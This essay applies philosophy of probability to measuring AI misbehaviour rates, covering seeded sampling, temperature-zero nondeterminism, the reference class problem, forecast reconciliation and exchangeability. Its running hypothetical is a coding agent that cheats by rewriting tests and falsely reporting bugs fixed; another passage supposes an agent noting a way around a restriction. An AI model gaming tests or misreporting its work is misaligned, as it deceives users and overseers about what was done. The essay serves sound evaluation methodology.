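Suppose that a model's next token decides whether it deletes a user's file. The sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1. If u is below 0.02, it picks the token that begins the delete command, and otherwise it picks a harmless one. Suppose also that seeds are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, and that 20,000 of them produce a u below 0.02. Seed 7 gives 0.613, say, and seed 8 gives 0.011. If the trial description includes the seed, then

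P(deletion | seed 7) = 0 and P(deletion | seed 8) = 1.

If the description says instead that the service picks a seed at random, with every seed equally probable, then

P(deletion) = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.02.

A thousand runs with seed 8 would delete the file every time, while a thousand runs with randomly picked seeds would delete it about 20 times. The two probabilities, 1 and about 0.02, do not conflict, because they belong to different kinds of trial. If the service always uses seed 8, the probability of deletion is 1 even if the description of the trial omits the seed. Popper would count the way the service picks seeds among the generating conditions.

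The 2% in this example is more than a measure of ignorance. If the service published each seed an hour before using it, anyone with a copy of the model could predict every run, but about 2% of runs would still delete the file.

An incompatibilist can fairly reply that the example is circular, because the 2% figure depends on the assumption that the service picks seeds at random. If another deterministic program picks them, each seed also has a probability of 0 or 1, so the same problem arises for the choice of seed.

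### The roulette wheel

The method of arbitrary functions, which the mathematician Henri Poincaré developed, is an attempt to get around this difficulty. Consider a roulette wheel with 36 pockets, alternately black and red, each 10 degrees wide. The croupier spins it at a starting speed V, and friction slows it at a constant rate δ, so it turns through V²/(2δ) degrees before it stops. If it starts at the edge of a black pocket, black wins when it turns through 0 to 10 degrees, red when it turns through 10 to 20, and so on.

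With δ at 50 degrees per second per second, a wheel that starts at 600 degrees per second makes exactly ten turns. Starting speeds from 600 to about 600.8 give black, speeds from about 600.8 to 601.7 give red, and the colours keep alternating in narrow bands. A change of about 0.14% in the starting speed can therefore change the winning colour.

Suppose a curve shows how often a croupier uses each speed. If the curve is smooth enough to be nearly flat across two neighbouring bands, the area above each black band will be almost the same as the area above the red band next to it, so black will win about half the time. A strong croupier and a weak one will have very different curves but get the same result. The method gets its name from the fact that almost any function will do for the curve.

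The method does not work with every curve, though. If the curve has spikes that put all the croupier's speeds in black bands, black always wins. Poincaré and later mathematicians pointed out that such spikes matter less and less as the number of pockets grows or the wheel's speed increases without limit. But real wheels have about 36 pockets and turn slowly. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow remarks that a wheel spinning at close to the speed of light would vaporise before it stopped on a colour. The method therefore needs another reason to rule out spikes.

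### Actual starting conditions or reasonable credences

In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens looks for the reason in how people actually spin wheels. He calls a process microconstant if the same share of starting conditions within any small range leads to a given outcome, and he calls that share the strike ratio. The strike ratio for black is a half on the ordinary wheel, and would be a third if only a third of the pockets were black.

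On Strevens's account, the probability of an outcome equals its strike ratio if two further conditions hold. First, the actual starting speeds in nearly all long series of spins must have a smooth distribution. Second, this smoothness must be robust, meaning that it would very likely have persisted if people had made more spins or made them in slightly different circumstances. Strevens uses frequencies only to establish smoothness, and he does not need the starting speeds to have probabilities of their own.

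The robustness condition is meant to separate lawlike frequencies from accidental ones. Suppose people draw 10,000 balls from an urn in which half the balls are red, and by a fluke 90% of the draws are red. Strevens objects to the finite frequentist's claim that the probability of red is then 90%, because another 500 draws would most likely have given about half red. He wants probabilities to support such claims about trials nobody made. His account gives red no probability of this kind if a trickster can control the wheel finely enough to get red 75% of the time, although a probability of about 75% might be derivable from the distribution of the trickster's spin speeds.

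Gallow uses credences instead. The starting distribution is one that a reasonable person could hold if they knew how the wheel works but had no other evidence. They would have no reason to be much more confident in a speed of 600.4 than in one of 601.2, so a distribution with spikes is unreasonable. Given fairly weak assumptions about rationality, this account implies a version of Lewis's Principal Principle.

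The philosopher Barry Loewer has objected to this kind of view, arguing that nobody's ignorance can explain how a gas behaves. Gallow agrees, and says that the physical process explains the frequencies, while the credences only show that those frequencies were to be expected. This answers Loewer well, but it makes a chance partly a fact about what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who wants a misbehaviour rate to be entirely a fact about the system and its use will prefer Strevens's account.

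### From roulette wheels to seeds

Neither philosopher discusses language models, so applying their accounts to a model's sampler is an inference. It is a small one, because Gallow discusses a slot machine that uses a pseudo-random number generator. The machine starts from a seed between 0 and 1. At each pull it multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the part after the decimal point. It pays out if the result is between 0.222 and 0.223. If the seeds are smoothly distributed, the probability that it pays out on the 300th pull is about 1/1000.

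A language model's seed corresponds to the starting speed of the wheel, and a draw below 0.02 corresponds to black. A good generator scatters the draws from neighbouring seeds across the range from 0 to 1, so about 2% of the seeds in any large block will lead to deletion. If a service takes its seeds from a clock that counts microseconds, any reasonably smooth spread of starting times should give a rate close to 2%, even if the service picks some seeds more often than others.

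The slot machine also shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose the casino's owners chose six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to decide which to use, and exactly one of the six pays out on the 300th pull. Relative to the die, the probability of a payout is 1/6. Gallow accepts that the payout has both a 1/6 chance and a 1/1000 chance, but says someone who knows the whole story should use 1/6, because they know something about the seed that the 1/1000 leaves out. Similarly, if a test script rotates through six seeds, the deletion rate in the example can only be a multiple of 1/6, so it will never be 2%.

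The two accounts give different answers in the extreme case of a script that always uses one seed. On Strevens's account there is no 2% probability, because the actual seeds are not spread out. On Gallow's there can still be a 2% chance relative to the generator, but because all the runs share a seed, it is a 2% chance that every run deletes the file and a 98% chance that none does. Anyone who knows what that seed does should ignore the 2%.

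Other failures are less obvious. A poor generator may give similar first draws for neighbouring seeds, so runs started at the same time with consecutive seeds tend to misbehave together. Seeds taken from the time of day could be correlated with the requests if risky requests mostly arrive at certain hours. A user who can set the seed could try random seeds until one leads to deletion, which would take about 50 tries on average.

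### Variation at temperature zero

Models running on shared servers often give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where one would expect the same response every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding and the way servers group requests into batches. The lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

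Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. To save time, the software adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting changes in the tokens' scores are usually tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything after that token may be different.

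None of this requires randomness in the hardware. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would produce the same responses, but a user can't control what other people send.

Like batching, changing the number or type of graphics processors can change a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The paper also found that in reasoning models, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers requested thousands of completions from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds and still found differences, though only at a small number of token positions.

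Rounding also affects token probabilities at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. This is probably because, under the formula for token probabilities, a small change in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.02 when p is 0.02. So rounding would hardly change the 2% in the file example directly, but it could change an earlier token and lead the model to a different point.

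Operators can remove this variation if they accept slower responses. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical responses about Feynman by using software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a version that also makes seeded sampling reproducible. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software.

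Variation at temperature zero does not refute the determinism objection, but it does show that fixing the weights, prompt and temperature is not enough to determine the output. The rest of the batch also matters, and an outside evaluator will rarely know what was in it. The 0.8% rate of "New York City" cannot safely be treated as a stable probability either, because batch sizes may not behave like the speeds of a roulette wheel, where outcomes alternate in narrow bands. If all small batches gave one answer and all large batches the other, the rate would depend on how busy the server was, and a test run at night could give a very different figure from one run at noon.

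### The incompatibilists' reply

The incompatibilists' best argument is that an event with a chance above zero should be possible given the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far. In a deterministic world, the laws and the past allow only one future. Once the service has picked seed 7, the model cannot delete the file, so it is hard to see what a 2% chance of deletion on that run could be.

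Compatibilists can answer that the 2% describes a kind of run, and that other runs of that kind do end in deletion. This answer fits long-run propensity theories, but it does not give the individual run a 2% chance once its description includes the seed. The incompatibilists seem to be right on that point.

They are less convincing if they conclude that the 2% only reflects ignorance. Gallow points out that a casino could not defend a loaded die by saying that nobody knew it was loaded. Similarly, a developer could not excuse a 2% deletion rate by saying that each deletion was inevitable given its seed. The rate depends on the model, the sampler and the supply of seeds, and changing any of these could change it.

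An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still refuse to call the 2% a chance, and Gallow allows that this part of the disagreement may be only verbal. Statistical tests will not settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deterministic process, the baker's transformation, that repeatedly stretches a square to twice its width, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. For almost any starting point, a record of whether the point is in the left or right half at each step looks like a series of fair coin tosses, even though it consists of the binary digits of the point's starting position.

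The seed might also come from electrical noise in the computer. If that noise is truly indeterministic, even an incompatibilist can say that the chance of deletion is 2% until the noise fixes the seed, and either 0% or 100% afterwards. Another service might run the same model with seeds from a deterministic clock and have the same 2% deletion rate. The incompatibilist would have to say that only the service using noise ever had a 2% chance of deleting the file, even though the two services might look the same in any number of test runs.

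## How the description of a trial changes its probability

Suppose a company tests a coding agent once on each of 1,000 programming tasks, and a judge finds that it cheated in 40 of the runs, for example by rewriting a test so that it passes and then reporting that the bug is fixed. No honest solution exists for 100 of the tasks, because their requirements contradict each other. The agent cheated on 35 of these impossible tasks and on 5 of the other 900. It therefore cheated in 4% of all runs, 35% of runs on impossible tasks, and about 0.56% of the rest.

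A customer then gives the agent an impossible programming task. The run counts as a run on a programming task, which suggests a probability of 4%, and as a run on an impossible task, which suggests 35%. Both counts are correct, and more runs of the same kinds would only make the two figures more precise.

Customers as a whole may see a different rate again. If 1% of their tasks are impossible, and the agent behaves on each kind of task as it did in the test, the rate in deployment is

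0.01 × 0.35 + 0.99 × 0.0056 ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%.

The test gave a misbehaviour rate of 4% because the company made impossible tasks ten times as common as they are in deployment. The mix also affects which tasks the misbehaviour comes from. Impossible tasks produced 35 of the 40 cases in the test, but would produce only about 39% of cases in deployment.

### The reference class problem

Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that any individual belongs to many classes, and that the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which William Smith wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. Smith is a 40-year-old American man and a heavy smoker, and these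 two groups have very different survival rates.

The problem may seem to affect only frequentists. In 2007, however, Hájek argued that the other main accounts have versions of it too.

A long-run propensity theorist has to decide which conditions the customer's run repeats. The propensity to produce cheating is about 4% for the set-up "give the agent a task from the company's list" and about 35% for "give it an impossible task from the list". On the logical account, which John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap developed, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion. The evidence that the agent has a programming task and the evidence that the task is impossible support the conclusion that it will cheat to different degrees.

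Subjectivists can avoid the problem by letting people hold any credences that obey the axioms. A customer may then choose 4%, 35% or 90%. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should rely on the resulting number. If subjectivists add that credences should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar objection to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's recommendation that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as credences. Calling the probabilities credences does not help a doctor decide which objective considerations to take into account.

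Hájek separates the metaphysical problem of whether an event has one true probability from the epistemological problem of which probability a person should use. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if every probability is conditional. The agent would then have no single probability of cheating, only a probability given each description of the trial. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

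### Broad classes and narrow ones

The class of impossible tasks is narrower and leaves out less of what matters, but it can also hide differences, so 35% may not be the figure the customer should use. Suppose the agent had permission to edit the test files in 40 of the 100 impossible tasks, and that 20 of the 100 used the programming language Rust. The results might be as follows.

| Class of impossible tasks | Runs | Runs with cheating | Rate |
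|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Agent can edit the tests | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Agent cannot edit the tests | 60 | 5 | 8.3% |
| Rust | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Other languages | 80 | 33 | 41% |
| Rust, and agent can edit the tests | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The customer's task is in Rust, and the agent can edit the tests. The rates in the two narrower classes are now 75% and 10%, and neither class contains the other, so we can't choose between them by preferring the narrower one. Only one run combines both features, and the agent behaved well in it, but a rate of 0% from a single run is almost no evidence of the true probability.

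Buchholz describes the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The court first used a class with one member, his last trip, and multiplied that trip's amount by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. A higher court rejected the resulting sentence for lack of "specific evidence". The second estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but legal scholars asked why the class should not be all smugglers there, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, so toll collectors there were another possible class.

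Unlike the court, AI evaluators can repeat the individual case. Suppose the company runs the one Rust task with editable tests 200 more times, with new seeds, and the agent cheats in 120 of them. The probability of cheating on that exact prompt is then about 60%, and neither 75% nor 10% was a good estimate. However, the 200 runs are good evidence about only one prompt. The next customer will type something slightly different, and someone will again have to decide which earlier prompts it resembles.

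### Two rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's own rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. Buchholz cites formal results by the philosophers Paul Thorn and Christian Wallmann, according to which predictions from the narrowest class are the most accurate. In the example, though, the rule doesn't give an answer. One run is too few for reliable statistics, and when two larger classes overlap and their statistics conflict, Reichenbach thought people could only collect more data on the overlap. The company can do that by writing more impossible Rust tasks with editable tests, but a customer who needs an answer today cannot.

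The rule is also vague about how much data is enough. The 75% figure, from 40 runs, has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the 35% figure, from 100 runs, has a standard error of about 5. Most people would accept the extra 2 points to avoid mixing tasks with such different rates, but they would not narrow the class from 40 runs to one. How far they should narrow it depends on how different the narrower classes are, which they don't yet know.

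A more basic objection is that the rule makes the probability depend on how much testing someone has done. If the company tests more Rust tasks, the narrowest adequate class changes, and the probability for the customer's task might fall from 75% to 60% even though neither the agent nor the task has changed. The rule therefore makes more sense as advice about estimating the true probability than as an account of what it is.

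Salmon proposed a different rule, which is to use the broadest homogeneous class. A feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

One starts with the broadest class of trials and divides it by every relevant feature, but not by irrelevant ones, because that wastes data. A class is homogeneous when no further division would change the probability.

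Salmon's rule does well on the example at first. Permission to edit the tests is clearly relevant, since it raises the rate from 35% to 75%. The rate hardly differs between Rust and other languages when the agent could not edit the tests. It cheated on 2 of 19 such tasks in Rust (10.5%) and 3 of 41 in other languages (7.3%). The overall rate for Rust is only 10% mainly because the agent could edit the tests in just one of the 20 Rust tasks. Someone following Salmon would probably ignore the language and give the customer 75%.

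That answer is reasonable, but nobody could confirm from these data that the class is homogeneous. If the company checks 20 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of looking relevant by accident, and the checks are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could also miss relevant features. Suppose half of the 900 possible tasks involve a deadline, and a deadline doubles the probability of cheating from 0.37% to 0.74%. The company should then expect about 3.3 cases with a deadline and 1.7 without, a difference far too small to detect.

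Roth and Tolbert (2025) raise this difficulty in its general form in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*. A class is homogeneous only if the probability of the outcome stays the same in every part, however the class is divided, so nobody can find or verify a homogeneous class with finite data and computation. If classes may be divided by seed, the only homogeneous classes in a deterministic system are those in which the agent always cheats or never does.

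Buchholz thinks deep neural networks can sometimes escape the trade-off between narrow classes and adequate data. When trained on very many examples, each with very many features, some networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Buchholz compares this to drawing reliable conclusions from a very narrow class. Roth and Tolbert disagree because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same individual. This seems to refute the idea that a network has found the individual's one correct class, though the network may still be the best available predictor.

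### Choosing a description for a decision

If no rule selects a single class, one can follow Hájek and give a probability only relative to a description. Which description to use then depends on the decision. A company estimating how many complaints to expect from a million customer tasks should use 0.9%, which gives about 9,000 cases. A customer who has checked that their task is possible should use 0.56%. An engineer deciding whether to let the agent edit test files should compare 75% with 8.3%, and perhaps run an experiment to test whether the permission causes the difference. A customer whose projects are so badly specified that 30% of the tasks are impossible should expect a rate of about 11%.

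All of these people can be right at once. It would be a mistake to use a rate for a decision about a different mix of cases, for example by promising every customer that the agent cheats 0.9% of the time.

A short description may not be enough to fix the rate, however. "Given that the task is impossible" yields 35% only if the agent can edit the tests in 40% of impossible tasks, as in the company's list. If it can do so in 80% of them, the rate is

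0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.083 ≈ 62%.

Hájek suggested that frequentists could at least give the probability that John Smith will live to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects on similar grounds that different mortality tables can give different ratios for the same description. So a trial description also has to state how features vary. The 0.9% estimate for deployment depends on the assumption that customers' impossible tasks resemble the test's.

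### Making many predictions agree

A company that runs an agent on millions of tasks might want a separate probability for each task, so that it can have people check the riskiest ones. Each probability depends on which class of tasks the forecaster puts the task in. Roth and Tolbert argue that two forecasting programs that fit the data equally well need not disagree about most of the tasks, and they describe a procedure that removes most of the disagreement.

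Let f(e) be the probability that a program assigns to task e, and let F(e) be 1 if the agent cheats on it and 0 if not. The program is ε-consistent on a class S if its average prediction for tasks in S is within ε of the rate observed there:

| E[f(e) | e in S] − E[F(e) | e in S] | ≤ ε.

A program that predicts 4% for every task in the company's test is consistent on the class of all tasks but 31 points too low on the impossible ones. Adding 31 points to its prediction for each impossible task corrects this. If a class contains a share μ of all tasks and the average prediction for that class is wrong by Δ, shifting those predictions by Δ lowers the program's mean squared error (its Brier score) by μΔ². Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed in 2018 that repeating such corrections can make a program consistent on any chosen collection of classes at once, a property they called multicalibration.

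Two programs may both be consistent on all the classes someone has thought of and still disagree. Roth and Tolbert's procedure, which they call Reconcile, uses the disagreement to construct a new class:

1. Find the tasks on which the two predictions differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share ε of all tasks, stop.
2. Divide them into tasks where the first program's prediction is higher and tasks where the second's is higher, and take the larger group.
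3. Compare each program's average prediction for that group with the observed rate. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one must be wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Shift that program's predictions for the group by the size of its error, and start again.

Each correction lowers a squared error by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8. Since a squared error cannot fall below zero, the procedure must stop within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³.

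The 100 impossible tasks are an example, with ε set to 5 points. Program 1 uses permissions to predict 75% where the agent can edit the tests and 8.3% where it can't. Program 2 uses the programming language to predict 10% for Rust and 41% for everything else. Both programs' predictions average 35% over the impossible tasks, so they are equally good on that class.

Program 1 predicts a higher rate of cheating than Program 2 on all 40 tasks with editable tests, where Program 2's predictions average about 40%. The observed cheating rate on these tasks is 75%, so Program 2's average prediction rises by about 35 points. Program 2's prediction is too high on the 41 tasks in other languages where the agent cannot edit the tests. The agent cheated on 3 of these, so the prediction falls from 41% to about 7%. After these changes, the two programs' predictions agree to within 5 points on 99 of the 100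 tasks.

For the single Rust task with editable tests, Program 1 still predicts 75% and Program 2 about 45%. The procedure stops there because one task in 100 is below the threshold. Roth and Tolbert claim to reduce the reference class problem for large numbers of predictions, but acknowledge that it remains for individual cases.

A real application would need fresh data and many more than 100 tasks. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 data points would be enough for two programs with initial squared errors of at most 0.1 to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Many companies could collect that much data. But a 5-point margin is very coarse for rare misbehaviour, since predictions of 0.1% and 4% would count as agreeing. A constant prediction of 0.56% would have a squared error of about 0.0055 on possible tasks. With that initial error and a margin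 of 0.1 points, the same formula gives around seven billion data points. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same source as the data, so two programs reconciled on test tasks might both be wrong about customers' tasks.

### Probabilities as outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen goes further than Roth and Tolbert and says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In Höltgen's view, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone makes an abstraction of the situation by choosing which features to consider, then applies a predictor, such as a formula, a table or a computer model. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by describing her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looking up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she was entitled to call this her own risk, provided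 she understood that it depended on the method and that there was no uniquely true figure.

People can judge a method by whether it is calibrated on the sets of events they care about. Predictions p₁ to p_d are calibrated on a set of d events if their sum equals the number of those events that occur. For example, predicting a 0.9% chance of cheating on each of a million customer tasks is calibrated if the agent cheats on 9,000 of them, even if nothing about any individual task singles out 0.9%.

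Which sets matter depends on what is at stake. Suppose each case of cheating costs $100 on an impossible task, because the customer soon notices the contradiction, and $10,000 on a possible one. Among a million tasks, there would be 3,500 cases on impossible tasks and 5,500 on possible ones, costing about $55 million. Someone who used 0.9% for every task would get the number of cases right but expect a cost of about $89 million. Höltgen proves that predictions give the correct total if they are calibrated separately on each set of events with the same value to the person deciding. In this example, separate rates for possible and impossible tasks are enough, without dividing the tasks by programming language.

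This is a good answer for anyone who makes many similar decisions, because they can choose classes to suit their purpose and stop dividing when further detail would not change what they do. They still have to predict whether a method will be calibrated in future. Höltgen shows that a badly calibrated method will rarely look good on a large sample. If its average error over a whole population is 20 points, at most 0.4% of possible samples of 500 will show an error below 5 points. But this result helps only if there is reason to think the sample is unbiased, and the company's test was biased towards impossible tasks. Deciding whether past and future cases are alike in the relevant ways takes much of the same judgement as choosing a reference class.

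### Relative and subjective

The probability of cheating can depend on a description that people choose and still be objective. Speed is also relative, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A car may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the road and 20 relative to the lorry in front. People choose which speed to report, but a driver who believes that the car is doing 60 relative to the road is wrong. Similarly, an engineer who puts the agent's cheating rate on the company's impossible tasks at 5% is wrong.

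The distinction becomes less clear when a description does not determine the mix of cases. The company's list and a year of customers' requests each contain a definite mix of tasks, but "impossible programming tasks in general" does not, so anyone who gives a probability for it has to decide how much weight each kind of task gets. If the weights rest only on their own judgement, the result is partly a credence, even if they measured the rate for each kind of task accurately.

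People can also mislead through their choice of description. After seeing the results, the company could decide that impossible tasks are unrealistic, remove them and report 0.56%. That rate would be true under the new description, but it would be misleading because readers will apply it to a product whose customers do sometimes set impossible tasks. Stating the description before running the test makes this harder, and stating it in full lets readers check whether it fits their own use.

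Höltgen would resist calling any of these probabilities objective. Even roulette odds depend on ignoring information. In the 1960s the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the ball's position better than the usual odds did. The device gave them a finer description of each spin, under which the probabilities were different, although the ball still landed on each number as often as before. Höltgen agrees that whether predictions match the observed counts is an empirical matter, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the word "objective" requires one privileged description. If it does, the agent has no objective probability of cheating on a customer's task, but it has many if the word requires only a definite answer under each fully stated description.

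### Events that happen once

All of this assumes repeated cases, but some of the most discussed probabilities in AI policy concern an event that could happen only once, such as human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no reference class exists for such an extinction. They call the difference between one-off events and others "a matter of degree, not kind". Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to its chance of landing heads. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data set, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class for a political event is harder, but still possible. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement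 or a forced currency conversion.

People have proposed reference classes for extinction by AI such as extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these provides information about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes replace a reference class. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and calculate how much energy an impact would need to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI.

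Without either, the estimates are credences, and they vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people who disagreed about the issue. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. These groups cannot run trials until their figures agree, as the two laboratories in the earlier example of stable frequencies could.

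Forecasters reply that a probability for a one-off event can still be good or bad. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events that the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, even though each event is unique. A business that used the team's numbers would do better than one that used random numbers. On this view, it would be perverse to refuse to call 17% the chance of such an event.

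This defence in effect replaces the class of events with a class of forecasts. Each trial is now a forecast by Samotsvety, which has made many. But a forecast about extinction may not belong in the same class as forecasts about elections and impeachments, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it doesn't. Few people would believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year just because that person had an excellent record on elections.

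They also show that a forecaster's record would reveal very little about skill with tiny probabilities. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore put one-in-a-million risks at 1%, ten thousand times too high, and still look excellent.

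This is a strong argument against treating any of the published figures as a measurement, but a weaker one against giving figures at all. Astral Codex Ten points out that people who avoid numbers still have to say something like "unlikely", which conveys less, and that a 5% chance and a 25% chance may call for different plans. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and object only to basing costly public policies on such numbers. But they believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay pointed out that this judgement concerns the same unprecedented event, so uncertainty about reference classes counts against it too.

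## The mathematics of repeated trials and failure-free testing

Evaluators can run a model thousands of times and count how often it misbehaves, which they can't do for a one-off event like human extinction. How much they learn from each extra run depends on how the runs are related. The two conditions that matter most are independence and exchangeability, which are easy to confuse.

### Independence and exchangeability

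Let Xᵢ be 1 if trial i ends in misbehaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The trials are independent if the probability of any series of results is the product of the probabilities of the separate results:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x₁) × … × P(Xₙ = xₙ).

If every trial also has the same probability p of misbehaviour, a particular series with k misbehaviours in n trials has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

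Someone who doesn't know p should not treat the trials as independent in their credences. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, point out that treating them as independent would rule out learning, because the credence for the next trial would stay the same whatever had happened before. But an evaluator who has seen 300 misbehaviours in 300 runs ought to expect another one.

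The evaluator can reasonably believe that the order of the results makes no difference. Trials are exchangeable for a person who gives the same probability to every ordering of the same results. With three trials and one misbehaviour, for example, that person must consider the series 100, 010 and 001 equally probable.

Fortini and Petrone illustrate the difference with an urn that contains white and coloured balls in unknown proportions. If someone returns each ball before drawing the next, no draw physically influences another. But each draw is evidence about the urn's contents, so a person's credences about the draws are dependent. They are also exchangeable, because the order of the draws carries no information. For de Finetti, exchangeability described what a person knows, not a physical property of the draws.

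### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that if an infinite series of results is exchangeable, there is a distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any series of n results with k misbehaviours has probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

The person's credences are the same as if someone had drawn a value of p from μ and then run independent trials with that probability. No actual draw is needed, since the urn's contents are fixed and μ only describes uncertainty about them. It also follows that the relative frequency of misbehaviour converges with probability 1, and μ gives the person's credences about its limit.

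For μ, statisticians often choose a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b). After r misbehaviours in n trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r), so the credence that the next trial will end in misbehaviour is

(a + r) / (a + b + n).

The starting values *a* and *b* work like a record of *a* misbehaviours in *a* + *b* earlier trials. Suppose a trusting evaluator starts with Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, and a suspicious one starts with Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of 50%. After 12 misbehaviours in 1,000 trials, their credences that the system will misbehave in the next trial are about 1.2% and 1.7%. After 1,200 in 100,000, both are about 1.20%.

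So when people who deny objective probabilities put error bars on an "unknown p", they can only mean a limiting frequency they are uncertain about. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes the theorem as a subjective explanation of why limiting frequencies exist. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, gives the example of a program that prints 1 or 0, and might be calculating a digit of pi or sampling electrical noise. Someone who considers the runs exchangeable, and knows only that the long-run frequency of 1s is f, should have credence f that the next run will print 1.

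However, the theorem does not guarantee that the frequencies will converge, and a person who judges the trials exchangeable may be wrong. An evaluator will probably justify that judgement by citing facts about the set-up, such as that every run used the same weights, prompt and settings. An objectivist can fairly say that the subjectivist relies on the same physical knowledge but introduces it at a different point.

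The series must also be infinite, or at least able to continue indefinitely. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that the result is false in general for finite series. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, knows that exactly one of them triggers misbehaviour, and runs each once in random order. The results are exchangeable, but once the misbehaviour has occurred it cannot occur again. In a mixture of independent trials, one misbehaviour never makes the next less probable, so no such mixture can describe these results.

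### When the order of trials matters

Exchangeability fails in several common situations. If an agent keeps notes between runs and in run 10 writes down a way around a restriction, misbehaviour will be more common from run 11 onwards. If the developer replaces the model after run 500, the earlier results may be weak evidence about the later ones. A homework assistant gets different requests in exam season than in August, so a log of its failures is not exchangeable over the year.

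When evaluators sample each of several prompts repeatedly, the results may not be fully exchangeable, because two responses to one prompt are usually more alike than responses to different prompts. If the first 50 results come from prompt A and the next 50 from prompt B, swapping the 2nd result with the 51st can change the probability of the series. The order of results within each prompt still doesn't matter. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability.

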